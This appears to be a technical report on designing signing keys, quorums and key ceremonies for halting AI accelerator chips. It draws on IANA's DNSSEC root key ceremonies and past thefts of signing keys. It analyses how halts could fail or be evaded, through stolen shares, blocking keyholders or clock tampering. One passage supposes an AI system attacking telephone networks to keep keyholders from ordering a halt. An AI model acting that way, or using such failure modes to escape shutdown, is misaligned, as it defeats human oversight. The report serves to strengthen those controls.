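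Several teams are working on threshold signing for ML-DSA. In September 2025 a talk listed by NIST (2025) covered an efficient version for up to six parties, which would be enough for a three-of-five quorum. TALUS, one of the schemes in the July programme, moves the repeated attempts to a preparation stage. About 32% of its random values are usable, so keyholders need roughly three tries to find one, and signing then takes a single round. With three of five keyholders, its designers measured signing times of 1.52 milliseconds with trusted hardware and 4.09 milliseconds without it. These speeds hardly matter for a halt order, because people will take hours to approve it.

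TALUS's security record matters much more. Researchers found a way to recover the key from an earlier version, and the TALUS team revised its slides in September to describe a fix. A flaw like this is in the signing procedure, not the ML-DSA signature itself, so keyholders could switch procedures without changing the chips. But switching would not help if an attacker had already recovered a fused key.

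Hash-based signatures, another post-quantum family, rest on especially well-understood assumptions, but their signing keys are hard to split. Brandão and Peralta do not expect an efficient general method for doing so, but suggest that the parties could share a large stock of single-use keys in advance. This might be practical for halt orders but not for billions of licences, because a halt key may sign only a handful of messages in its lifetime.

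Counting separate signatures avoids this difficulty, since each keyholder can sign independently with ordinary ML-DSA. The keys are much bigger, at 1,952 bytes each in the middle-strength version. Storing five of them would take about 78,000 bits. At one transistor per bit, that is nearly twice as many transistors as one of Petrie's blocks now contains, and across 10,000 blocks it would take up about 1% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100. Storing only a fingerprint of the keys would avoid most of these extra transistors, although the chip would still need a circuit for checking ML-DSA signatures.

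### NIST's threshold project

NIST is collecting threshold cryptography designs so that outside experts can examine them. Its project page lists 60 preliminary plans from three phases this year (NIST, 2026). They include FROST, at least three versions of threshold ML-DSA, and schemes for ECDSA, BLS and hash-based signatures. Some plans concern encryption or other tools.

Complete submissions, with working code, were originally due by 19 October 2026. In late November the page still gave no confirmed deadline. Brandão and Peralta expected an initial report in about 2027. It will describe the submissions and may recommend further work, but will not set a standard. A company designing a chip now could therefore build in a checker for ordinary ML-DSA signatures, but would have no NIST-approved procedure for splitting the key.

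Separate signatures currently seem like the better choice for a halt by order. They add little overhead, already work with post-quantum keys, and let the public see who approved a halt. The case for FROST is stronger if the keyholders are likely to change during the chips' lifetime, or if the chips must constantly check licences.

| Option | Cost on the chip | Rounds to sign | Who can tell who signed | Maturity in late 2026 |
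|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate signatures** | One public key per keyholder, or a fingerprint of the list; several checks | One | Anyone with the order | Ready, including with post-quantum keys |
| **Shamir sharing, then ordinary signing** | One key, one check | One, to collect the shares | Only those involved | Decades old, but exposes the key in use |
| **FROST (Schnorr)** | One key, one check | Two, or one after preparation | Only those involved | Detailed specification since 2024; not quantum-safe |
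| **Threshold BLS** | One key, a more complex check | One | Only those involved | Simple method, but no NIST standard; not quantum-safe |
| **Threshold RSA** | One large key, one check | One | Only those involved | Long-established, but joint key creation is hard; not quantum-safe |
| **Threshold ECDSA** | One key, one check | Two in the newest designs | Only those involved | Working protocols under study at NIST; not quantum-safe |
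| **Threshold ML-DSA** | One very large key or its fingerprint, a more complex check | One in TALUS, after preparation | Only those involved | Still research; an early version of TALUS leaked its key |

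## Setting the number of keyholders and the quorum

Splitting a key requires choosing the number of keyholders, *n*, and the quorum, *t*, which is the number who must sign. With a larger quorum, a thief must steal more shares, but signatures take longer to gather, and a few keyholders who are asleep or unwilling can prevent a signature.

### A worked example with seven keyholders

Suppose seven keyholders share a key for halt orders, and a coordinator has a 0.8 probability of reaching each one within an hour. (The probabilities here and below are illustrations, not estimates.) If the keyholders are independent of one another, the probability of reaching at least *t* of them is

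*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *t* to *i* = *n*,

where *p* is 0.8, *n* is 7 and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*. For a quorum of five, the terms are 0.275 for exactly five, 0.367 for exactly six and 0.210 for all seven, which add up to 0.852.

The same formula gives a thief's chances. If the thief has a 0.05 probability of stealing each share, *p* becomes 0.05.

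| Quorum | Chance of forming within an hour | Chance that a thief gets enough shares | Keyholders needed to block a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 of 7** | 99.96% | 4.4% | 6 |
| **3 of 7** | 99.5% | 0.4% | 5 |
| **4 of 7** | 97% | 0.02% | 4 |
| **5 of 7** | 85% | 6 in a million | 3 |
| **6 of 7** | 58% | 1 in 10 million | 2 |
| **7 of 7** | 21% | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 |

Requiring four signatures instead of three cuts the risk of theft by a factor of about 19 and lowers availability by less than three percentage points. Requiring a fifth lowers availability by more than eleven points. However, the coordinator can keep calling keyholders after the first hour, so a quorum of five might still be reasonable if officials expect most dangers to develop over days.

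Splitting a key does not always make it safer. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* warns that extra shares give an attacker more targets, which can outweigh the benefit when the threshold is low. In this example, a thief would have a 5% chance of stealing an undivided key and a 4.4% chance of stealing at least two of seven shares. If any one keyholder could sign alone, the thief would have a 30% chance of stealing a share that could sign.

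### Why halt by lapse reverses the rule

When *t* of *n* keyholders must sign, any *n* − *t* + 1 of them can prevent a signature, because they leave only *t* − 1 willing signers. *Stages update*, by L2BEAT, which assesses the security of blockchain networks, applies this to security councils. These are groups of keyholders who can change a network's code in an emergency. Four members can block a council that needs ten of thirteen signatures, and a single member could block it if all thirteen were needed.

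A blocking group prevents a halt under halt by order but causes one under halt by lapse. If five of seven keyholders must sign each renewal, any three can stop the chips by refusing. With *n* keyholders, the number needed to keep the chips running and the number needed to stop them always add up to *n* + 1. A designer who wanted five of the seven to agree before the chips stopped would therefore have to set the renewal quorum at three, and a thief with three shares could then keep the chips running.

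A high quorum therefore protects against different people in the two designs. Under halt by lapse with a five-of-seven quorum, a thief who wants to license chips still has only a 6-in-a-million chance of success. But a saboteur needs to disable only three keyholders, and if he has a 5% chance of disabling each one, he has a 0.4% chance of success.

Vitalik Buterin's *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025) shows how much these risks can differ. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, assumes that each council member has a 10% chance of being "broken", which means signing wrong decisions and refusing to sign right ones. If a council needs six of eight signatures, there is about a 0.002% chance that enough members break to force a wrong decision, and a 3.8% chance that enough break to block a right one.

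Accidents matter more under halt by lapse because the keyholders have to sign so often. Suppose each keyholder runs an automated signer that misses one renewal in a hundred, and the chips need two renewals a day. A seven-of-seven quorum would miss a renewal about once a week, while a five-of-seven quorum would miss one about every 40 years. If licences lasted for days, the signers could try again after a missed renewal before the chips stopped.

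### Keyholders who fail together

In theory, adding keyholders can improve both availability and security. With the same probabilities as before, a quorum of five out of nine is better than four out of seven on both measures. It forms within an hour 98% of the time, and a thief's chance of getting enough keys falls to 1 in 30,000.

The Ronin bridge, which moved cryptocurrency between two blockchains, had a quorum of five out of nine keys. Ronin's *Back to Building* describes how an attacker defeated the quorum in March 2022. Sky Mavis, the game company behind the bridge, held four of the keys. In November 2021 the Axie DAO, an organisation associated with one of its games, had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf to help with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The attacker got into Sky Mavis's systems through one employee, took control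 of its four keys, and used the old permission to obtain a fifth signature. The attacker then took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million of a dollar-pegged currency, worth more than $500 million in total. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later.

The binomial formula fails here because it treats each theft as independent. If a thief had a 5% chance of breaking into Sky Mavis, and the break-in gave him five signatures, his chance of success was 1 in 20, not the 1 in 30,000 the formula gives.

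Sky Mavis said it would raise the quorum to eight of nine, as Fortune (2022) reported, and it later began adding keyholders. The higher quorum would have stopped this attacker, but it would also let any two keyholders block a signature. That may be tolerable for a bridge, where a delay mostly inconveniences customers. For a halt order, a quorum of eight of nine would form within an hour only 44% of the time in the example above.

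A shared weakness can also defeat a quorum of any size. Suppose all seven keyholders use the same model of hardware security module, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw exposing every share. The risk of theft is then at least 1%, whether the quorum is three or seven. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) suggests comparing threshold systems partly by how much their components differ in location, operator, supplier and operating system.

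According to Base, a network run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a security council that approves upgrades must have at least eight members and a quorum of at least 75%. Enough members to block a decision must also come from outside the main operator. Ronin's quorum was too low for this standard, but it would have met the outside-member requirement on paper, because five keys could block a decision and five of its nine belonged to others. The forgotten permission left only four independent keys, one too few to block a decision. For a halt key, designers should count how many separate break-ins or court orders would give someone a quorum, and recount whenever keyholders change their arrangements.

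Availability can fail in the same way. An AI system that attacked telephone networks would make all the keyholders harder to reach just when someone needed a halt order. Seven separate routes to seven keyholders would help only if the routes did not depend on the same network.

### Nested and weighted quorums

A plain quorum treats all keyholders alike. A nested quorum requires signatures from particular groups, for example one chipmaker, one government and any two of five other institutions. With separate signatures, the chip can check each group against its own list. With a split key, the keyholders can make *d* the sum of three secret numbers. The chipmaker holds one, the government holds another, and the five institutions hold shares of the third, any two of which are enough to use it.

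Under halt by order, this rule gives the chipmaker and the government each a veto, while the other five institutions can block a halt only if four of them refuse. The vetoes make an emergency signature much less likely. The coordinator has to reach both the chipmaker and the government, and there is a 36% chance that at least one of them will be unreachable. As a result, the four required signatures can be collected within an hour only 64% of the time, compared with 97% if any four of the seven keyholders can sign.

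Under halt by lapse, either of them alone could stop every chip. A government might want that power for itself but would probably not want to give it to a company.

A weighted quorum gives some keyholders more than one share. If the chipmaker and the government hold four shares each, the five other institutions hold one each, and a signature needs ten of the thirteen shares, the result is the same as the nested rule. The chipmaker and the government can each block a signature, because the remaining keyholders have only nine shares. If the chipmaker and the government hold two shares each instead, and a signature needs five of the nine shares, neither has a veto, because the other five institutions can sign without them.

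Another way to avoid a veto is to give each essential seat several keyholders, any of whom can sign for it. The third rule in this table does this, but it needs three more keyholders.

| Rule | Who could block a signature | Chance of forming within an hour | Thief's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any 4 of 7** | Any four keyholders | 97% | 1 in 5,200 |
| **Chipmaker, government and 2 of 5 others** | The chipmaker; the government; any four others | 64% | 1 in 18,000 |
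| **1 of 2 chipmakers, 1 of 3 governments and 2 of 5 others** | Both chipmakers; all three governments; any four others | 95% | 1 in 3,200 |
| **5 of 9 shares, with two each for the chipmaker and government** | Any group holding five shares | 95% | 1 in 1,500 |

Vetoes can be hard to spot in larger nested rules, but one can find them systematically by working out who can block each group, then which groups can block the whole. *On the Composition of Secret Sharing Schemes Related to Codes* (Márquez-Corbella, Martínez-Moro and Suárez-Canedo, 2012) defines the "dual" of a signing rule as the groups whose absence leaves too few people to sign. It also cites the result that justifies this two-step method, which is that the dual of a nested rule is the nested combination of its parts' duals.

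Optimism is a rollup, a network that processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum. Under its *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements*, the security council and the Optimism Foundation must both approve any change to its code. The council's approval requires ten of its thirteen members, so either the foundation or any four council members can block a change.

### Fewer signatures to halt than to restart

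The keyholders could also set a smaller quorum for stopping the chips than for restarting them. Stopping them needlessly for a few hours costs money and may endanger people who depend on them, but failing to stop them in an emergency might allow irreversible harm. A restart can usually wait while more people examine the evidence.

A fast halt also gives the larger group time to think. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) argues that members check proposals less carefully under time pressure, and that an attacker could create an emergency to get a malicious change approved. L2BEAT therefore prefers to let the network's operator pause the network for a limited time while the council investigates. Buterin would let any single council member delay withdrawals for a week or two. Lewellen, who co-wrote guidance from the security company OpenZeppelin, suggests a simple majority for a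 pause and a higher quorum for code changes.

But a small group is easier to bribe or rob, and it may be able to make its halt permanent. Suppose three of seven keyholders can order a halt, but five must sign a restart. The three who ordered the halt can refuse to sign, leaving only four possible signers. If *h* of *n* keyholders can order a halt, the others can overrule them only if the restart quorum is no higher than *n* − *h*, which is four in this example. Otherwise the halt needs an expiry date.

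Security councils and similar groups already use unequal quorums.

| System | Who can stop it | Who can restart it early | Longest stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ZKsync, short freeze** | 3 of 8 council members | 6 of 8 | 12 hours |
| **ZKsync, long freeze** | 6 of 8 council members | 6 of 8 | 7 days |
| **Optimism** | The foundation, or 10 of 13 council members | 10 of 13 council members | 3 months, or 6 if someone combines a local and a global pause |
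| **Lido deposits** | Any 1 of 6 guardians | The contract's owner | Until the owner lifts it |

ZKsync's *Schedule 3* also prevents its council from freezing the network repeatedly. After one short and one long freeze, the council can't freeze it again until an emergency upgrade, which needs approval from six council members, five members of a separate guardian group and three signers from a foundation.

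A change to ZKsync's council in April 2026 made it possible for three members to order a short freeze that the other members cannot end on their own. The ZKsync Security Council (2026) proposed shrinking from twelve members to eight, and token holders agreed. The quorum for ending a freeze fell from nine to six, but the quorum for a short freeze stayed at three. Before the change, the nine members who had not ordered a freeze could end it. Now only five such members remain, one short of the quorum. This is a minor problem for ZKsync because short freezes expire after 12 hours, but it would be a serious one for chips if the halt had no expiry.

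Optimism's foundation can pause the network but cannot restart it. If a pause expires, nobody can pause the network again until the council resets the mechanism. The council can also revoke the foundation's power to pause at any time. L2BEAT requires pauses by outsiders to expire, because someone could otherwise bribe a few council members to prevent a restart.

The closest parallel to halt by lapse is Lido, a service that pools customers' ether and deposits it to earn rewards. Four of its six guardians must sign to permit a deposit, so any three could stop deposits by refusing to sign. One guardian alone can also stop deposits by sending a separate pause message. Chips could combine the two designs by requiring five of seven keyholders to renew licences and allowing a smaller number to send a halt order.

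The smaller quorum should only be able to halt the chips. In April 2026, the cryptocurrency trading platform Drift lost about $280 million, according to Fortune (2026). BlockSec found that an attacker had tricked two of Drift's five council signers into approving transactions in advance, and that those two signatures were enough to take over the whole platform.

A large quorum can be fast enough for some emergencies. Arbitrum, another rollup, requires nine of its twelve council members to approve emergency action. In April 2026 the council froze about $71 million of ether from a theft the previous weekend, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Releasing the money requires a further decision by Arbitrum's governance. In the replies to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), several people supported the freeze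 but objected that there was no published rule for when the council could use such a power. Written criteria would matter even more if three people could stop a country's AI chips.

When a halt expires, the chips might also start running the same harmful system again, a danger that an expiring pause on withdrawals mostly avoids. One answer is to let three of the seven keyholders order a 12-hour halt and require five to extend it. If the coordinator has a 0.95 probability of reaching each keyholder within 12 hours, at least five will be available 99.6% of the time, though they might still disagree. The chips would need a clock that their owners could not move forward. Petrie's usage counter could not time the halt, because a halted chip performs no operations to count.

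## Storing and using the keys: the internet root key ceremonies as a model

A quorum protects a halt key only if its members can store the key safely and still reach it in an emergency. The best-documented model is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker who forged an entry could send people to a false website, so a system called DNSSEC adds signatures to the entries. The operator of each level signs a statement of which keys are valid one level down, starting with the root key. Computers that check these signatures keep a copy of the root's public key, much as a chip would contain a fused key, and trace each signature back to it.

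The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) looks after the root key on behalf of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names. It uses the key about four times a year, each time in a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure called a key ceremony.

### One ceremony, step by step

IANA keeps the root key at two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has its own signing devices and backups. A normal ceremony needs at least 13 people, based on the list in IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. The main steps below follow IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) and *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025).

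1. Verisign, the company that publishes the top level of the directory, sends IANA the public keys it wants certified for the next quarter.
2. The ceremony administrator and a witness escort two safe controllers into the safe room. One controller knows the combination of the safe that holds the hardware security modules. The other knows the combination of the safe that holds the smart cards.
3. The second safe contains a deposit box for each of seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from the technical community with no ties to IANA, ICANN or Verisign. Opening a box takes the officer's own key and a second key that the administrator holds. Inside is a smart card in a tamper-evident bag, which shows if anyone has opened it.
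4. Three of the seven officers' cards go into the signing device, one at a time, to activate it.
5. The administrator loads Verisign's request. A Verisign representative reads out its fingerprint, in person or by phone, so that everyone can check it is the right file. Alternatively, the software can trace the request to the previous one.
6. The device signs. The administrator copies the result onto portable media and deactivates the device.

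The PIN for every smart card is 11223344, and IANA publishes it. The protection comes from the safes, the boxes and the people watching.

Seven other people, the recovery shareholders, hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them can rebuild that key. They keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places, and once a year they must prove they still have them. They can't sign anything on their own, because the encrypted backups stay at the two sites. IANA would need them if, for example, both signing devices at a site had lost their keys.

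An internal witness records every departure from the script, and an outside auditor watches as part of an annual audit. Members of the public can apply to attend, and IANA streams the ceremony live. The August 2026 ceremony was scheduled for four hours, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) offers the script, an annotated copy of it, the software, the device logs and footage from three cameras.

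The three-of-seven rule is weaker than a threshold signature, because each device contains the whole key and the cards only unlock it. The cards also never leave the site. IANA staff have drilled open the boxes of two officers who resigned, which shows that staff could bypass the officers, though hardly without leaving traces. Kim Davies, who runs IANA, explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020) that the design mainly guards against undetected access. If IANA detected a break-in, it could replace the key. Detecting a theft would help much less if the key were fused into the chips. That is a good reason to use separate signatures or FROST for a halt key, with the shares in different buildings, instead of copying IANA's arrangement.

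### The jammed safe of February 2020

On 11 February 2020, the day before IANA's fortieth ceremony, staff in El Segundo began replacing the locks on the safes. One safe would not open, although its lock indicated that the combination was correct. That evening, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) announced that the ceremony was postponed and might move to Virginia. But each site has its own seven crypto officers, so those who had travelled to California had no keys to the boxes in Virginia.

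IANA chose to drill the safe open. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reports that a locksmith needed about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drilling set off the safe's defences against burglars, and that staff guarded the site in shifts. Davies and his colleagues worried that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) gives the ceremony's start time as 01:00 UTC on 16 February, which was 76 hours late.

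The delay did no harm, because Verisign did not need the new signatures until April. A halt key would have no such margin in an emergency, and a spare site would help only if a quorum could reach it and use it.

### The pandemic ceremony of April 2020

Two months later, travel restrictions kept the officers from attending. Without a ceremony, computers checking DNSSEC signatures would have started rejecting the root's records in July, causing failures worldwide. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) sets out four options in order of preference: hold the ceremony as planned in Virginia, hold it with only US-based officers, hold it with only Los Angeles staff, or stop signing the root. ICANN's board approved the plan a week before the ceremony.

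IANA took the third option. Four officers wrapped their deposit-box keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent them to four different employees. On 23 April, seven people carried out the ceremony in El Segundo while the officers watched by video and could interrupt.

IANA's designers had always allowed for staff to run a ceremony alone in a disaster, but Davies acknowledged that the conditions for using this exception "had not been well defined". He also called the worldwide spread of keyholders "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from a disaster, although it protects against collusion. On a mailing list, Sergey Myasoedov had warned that opening the boxes without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in their role. The video partly addressed this objection, since each officer could see that his or her bag arrived intact. But officers watching by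 video could only protest, and could not refuse to hand over their keys as they could have in the room.

The staff also signed nine months of material instead of three, to avoid another ceremony that year. IANA kept the extra signatures and released them to Verisign one quarter at a time. On 16 November 2020, nearly seven months after the ceremony, IANA's key manager announced that Verisign had the last batch (Pavez 2020). IANA did the same in February 2021, when it signed material for the following three quarters (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremonies*).

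In TechTarget's *COVID-19 strains critical certificate authority processes*, Olaf Kolkman, one of the crypto officers, pointed out that signing every quarter limits the damage from a stolen Verisign key to about 90 days, and that keys prepared for later use give thieves longer to steal them. Two features reduced this risk. Each signature was valid only for a short, fixed period (the current limit is 21 days), and a thief could not use it without Verisign's matching private key. A halt order signed in advance would lack the second protection, because it needs no other key to take effect.

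### Why a halt needs a second key

IANA's policy requires it to be able to hold a ceremony on 30 days' notice. Planning normally starts six months ahead, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. Commercial keyholders can move faster, but travel still takes time. In April 2020 Arvid Vermote, head of security at the certificate company GlobalSign, had to destroy some possibly compromised keys. He told TechTarget that visiting one of three sites took an 18-hour day, including a drive across several countries and a stop at another office to collect secrets from a safe.

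DNSSEC avoids this problem by using two levels of keys. Verisign signs the root's records every day with an operational key of its own, and the root key only certifies that key. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign changes its key every three months, whereas the first change of the root key came after eight years. (The second took effect in October 2026, as JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, confirms.)

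A halt system could work the same way. The root halt key would stay offline, with its public key fused into the chips. At a ceremony, the root keyholders would sign a certificate, a short message that gives an operational public key, what that key can be used for and when it expires. In an emergency, the operational keyholders would sign the halt order and attach the certificate. The chip would check the certificate against the fused key, then check the order against the key in the certificate. With Ed25519 signatures, the certificate adds only about 100 bytes to each order.

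Those limits matter because the operational key is easier to steal. The certificate could, for example, let this key halt chips for up to 12 hours but not install firmware. A second operational key with a larger quorum could extend a halt or end it early.

Like timed halts, expiry dates work only if the owner can't change the chip's clock. Under halt by order, an owner who could set the clock forward would make every certificate look expired, and the chip would ignore halt orders. Under halt by lapse, a thief with an expired operational key would want to set the clock back so that the key's certificate looked valid again.

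### Who holds the faster key

A standing operational quorum could be on call at all hours, with signing devices close at hand. The nearest precedent is ICANN's third option, which assumed that a few staff near Los Angeles could hold a ceremony at short notice. With separate signatures or FROST, the members would not have to meet. They could examine the evidence and name the chips to stop.

But people who are always near their signing devices are easier to rob or threaten, and a group living in one city could all lose electricity or fall under the same court order. Volunteers also wouldn't be enough. IANA's crypto officers have no contractual duty to turn up, which is tolerable when a ceremony can wait a day. For example, staffing seven seats around the clock with people who are awake takes 1,176 hours a week, or about 30 full-time employees, each of whom an attacker could try to bribe. Letting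 members sleep with a pager nearby would require fewer people, but signing would take longer.

If the root keyholders certify a new operational key every 90 days, a thief can use a stolen key only until its certificate expires. But if the root keyholders missed a ceremony, the operational key would become unusable when the last certificate expired, as if it had been lost. IANA guards against this by holding each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers. Root keyholders could also certify several future keys at once, as IANA did in 2020. A stolen certificate would be useless without the matching private key, so the operational keyholders should store the private keys separately from the certificates.

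This option suits halt by lapse particularly well, because the machines that sign the licences are always online. It also combines easily with a standing quorum, whose members could receive a new key every quarter.

The fastest option is to sign halt orders in advance and seal them. Someone then only has to open an envelope and send the order, so the only remaining delay is the decision itself. However, anyone who opens the envelope can use the order, so a thief, a frightened employee or an official with a search warrant could stop the chips without any keyholder's agreement. A broken seal would show that the envelope had been opened, but only to someone who checked it, perhaps after the chips had stopped.

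Live-streaming the ceremony could leak a sealed halt order. IANA can show its signatures on camera because Verisign will publish them anyway, but anyone who copied a sealed order's message and signature from the stream could send the order.

The signers also have to guess what the emergency will be. They could prepare one order for each region or type of chip, but they would then have more orders to guard. IANA seems to have done something similar in August 2026, before the change of root key. Its four signing logs are named for going ahead, extending the current phase and two ways of backing out. Preparing for every outcome is practical when there are only four, but an AI emergency could involve any combination of data centres.

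Several measures would make sealed orders safer:

- The custodians could encrypt each order and divide the decryption key by Shamir's method. Exposing the secret in use hardly matters for an order that everyone is about to see. But the custodians then need a quorum to open it, which costs time.
- Each order could be valid for one quarter only and cause a halt of no more than 12 hours.
- If an order went missing, the keyholders could send the chips a harmless signed message with a higher serial number, so that they would reject the missing order. This would protect only the chips that received the message before the thief's order.

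A halt by lapse needs no signature, so the keyholders have nothing to seal. They also could not stockpile Petrie's licences to cover their own absence, because each one needs a fresh nonce from the chip.

| Option | Likely time to signature | What a thief gains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standing quorum** | Minutes to hours | With enough shares, the power to sign until the root keyholders cancel the key | Members are unreachable, or under the same pressure |
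| **Short-lived delegated keys** | Depends on who holds the key | The power to sign until the key expires | A missed ceremony leaves no valid key |
| **Sealed orders** | None, once someone decides | One ready-made halt for each order stolen | The order is stolen, out of date or too broad |

The best arrangement for halt by order is probably a standing quorum whose key the root keyholders renew each quarter. A few sealed orders could be a backup if an attack on communications kept the quorum from signing. Opening each order should require two people at the same site, and each should cause only a short halt.

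### A checklist for auditing custody

IANA's rules are a good starting point for an auditor, but a halt key could satisfy them and still take 30 days to use. The checklist below therefore adds tests of speed and of how the keyholders control operational keys and sealed orders.

| What to check | Evidence of sound custody |
|---|---|
| **Independence** | A current list gives each keyholder's employer, country and equipment supplier. No single break-in or court order would yield a quorum. |
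| **Creation of the key** | A recording covers every step, and the auditor can account for every copy and share. |
| **Access** | Nobody can be alone with a signing device, a backup or a sealed order. |
| **Seals** | The serial numbers on bags, cards and devices match the log of the last opening. |
| **Backups** | Shareholders prove possession every year, and staff have restored a test key using the same procedure. |
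| **Use of the key** | The device's own record of signatures matches the list of authorised orders, certificates and drills. |
| **What signers see** | Each signer confirms through a separate channel which chips an order covers and for how long. |
| **Speed** | Unannounced drills, including at night and on holidays, produce a valid order for a test chip within the target time. |
| **Spare site** | A quorum has signed there with the main site closed, without borrowing its people or equipment. |
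| **Operational keys** | Certificates limit what each key can do. Renewal ceremonies take place weeks before the old key expires. |
| **Sealed orders** | Each has a known location, two custodians and an expiry date. Witnesses watch staff destroy expired orders. |
| **Exceptions** | Written rules state who may depart from normal procedure and when, and a witness records each departure. |

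## Stolen and leaked signing keys: the record of hardware and software vendors

There are no cases of stolen halt keys, because no accelerator on sale has one. But companies that sign drivers, firmware and login tokens have lost control of their keys many times, and these cases are the best evidence of how a halt key might be stolen or leaked. In several of them, the key was simply stored in a file.

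### Keys that sign software

Windows checks the signatures on drivers, the programs that control a computer's hardware. A code-signing certificate ties a public key to a company's name, so anyone who steals the matching private key can sign malware as that company.

The makers of Stuxnet signed their malware with certificates belonging to two Taiwanese chip companies, Realtek and JMicron. Stuxnet was designed to secretly reprogram industrial control systems, such as those in power plants, according to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011). Its makers signed a driver with Realtek's certificate on 25 January 2010. An antivirus company in Belarus reported the malware on 17 June, and Verisign revoked the certificate on 16 July. A new version appeared the next day, signed with JMicron's certificate. ESET (2010), a security company, confirmed that JMicron had used the same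 certificate for genuine drivers.

How the thieves got the keys is still unknown. F-Secure, another security company, noted that both victims had offices in the same science park. In 2011 the related malware Duqu carried a valid signature from a third Taiwanese company, C-Media.

Kaspersky's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* explains that revoking the certificates stopped the thieves from signing more malware, but that Windows would still load the drivers they had already signed.

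Nvidia lost two code-signing certificates to Lapsus$, an extortion group that attacked it on 23 February 2022. The group gave Nvidia until 4 March to publish the source code of its drivers, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022). Vumetric's *Nvidia's Stolen Code-Signing Certs Used to Sign Malware* (2022) reports that researchers found malware signed with the certificates within days. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* says Windows still accepted them for drivers. The keys signed Windows drivers, not accelerator firmware, but Nvidia is also the company most likely to hold a chipmaker's halt key.

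On 31 March 2026, an automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. The job had access to OpenAI's signing certificate. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably had not obtained the certificate, but decided to replace it anyway. It stopped new software signed with the old certificate from getting Apple's approval, but put off full revocation until 8 May because revoking the certificate sooner could have stopped customers from opening genuine apps.

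### Keys fixed in the device

Intel Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware using a key whose fingerprint the manufacturer has fused into the hardware. A fused halt key would work in much the same way.

In spring 2023 an extortion group called Money Message stole 1.5 terabytes of data from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. It demanded $4 million and published the data when MSI refused, according to Wccftech's *MSI Breach Leaks Intel BootGuard & OEM Image Signing Keys*. Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* reports that the security company Binarly found MSI's private keys in the leaked source code. Four were Boot Guard keys, affecting 116 devices, and another 27 could sign firmware for 57 products. Intel told BleepingComputer that manufacturers generate their own Boot Guard keys, so these were not Intel's.

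*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that some firmware released in 2025 still relied on leaked Boot Guard keys, because manufacturers can't easily change a fused fingerprint. It also describes two similar leaks. In October 2022 someone posted firmware data on the code-sharing site GitHub, including private keys that affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In early 2025 two unencrypted Boot Guard keys turned up in an update package for Clevo computers, and some Gigabyte devices used the same keys.

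The failures known as PKfail began when American Megatrends International, which supplies firmware to computer makers, created test versions of the platform key, the master key for Secure Boot on a PC. It probably supplied them as examples, according to Binarly. Manufacturers shipped the test keys in 813 products, even though some of the keys were labelled "DO NOT TRUST". By 2023 the private half of one key was online.

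The oldest affected firmware dated from May 2012, Candid.Technology reports, and Binarly did not publish its findings until July 2024. According to Techzine, the problem had been on record since 2016, and computer owners had asked in public about the strange label. A platform key can be replaced, unlike a fused fingerprint. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws, recommended firmware updates and a tool for changing the key. Matrosov and Pagani found no affected devices among those released in early 2025.

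Chipmakers can make this kind of mistake too. Matrosov and Pagani report that AMD processors used an example key printed in a NIST document, which let Google researchers forge updates to the processors' lowest-level instructions.

In October 2026, Keystone, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, found that an attacker had used a flaw in its website to obtain the key its devices use to prove they are genuine. The factory writes this key permanently into each device, so it cannot be replaced. Keystone will destroy 18,835 unsold devices, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026). Scrapping the same number of accelerators at, for illustration, $30,000 each would cost about $565 million. Every Keystone device also contained the secret key itself, a weakness that a halt circuit would avoid.

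### Keys that sign login tokens

A login token is a signed message that shows a server a user has already logged in. It resembles an operating licence because computers issue both automatically and in large numbers.

In May 2023 a hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators linked to the Chinese government, began using a Microsoft key to sign tokens that let it read other people's email. It reached the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private experts.

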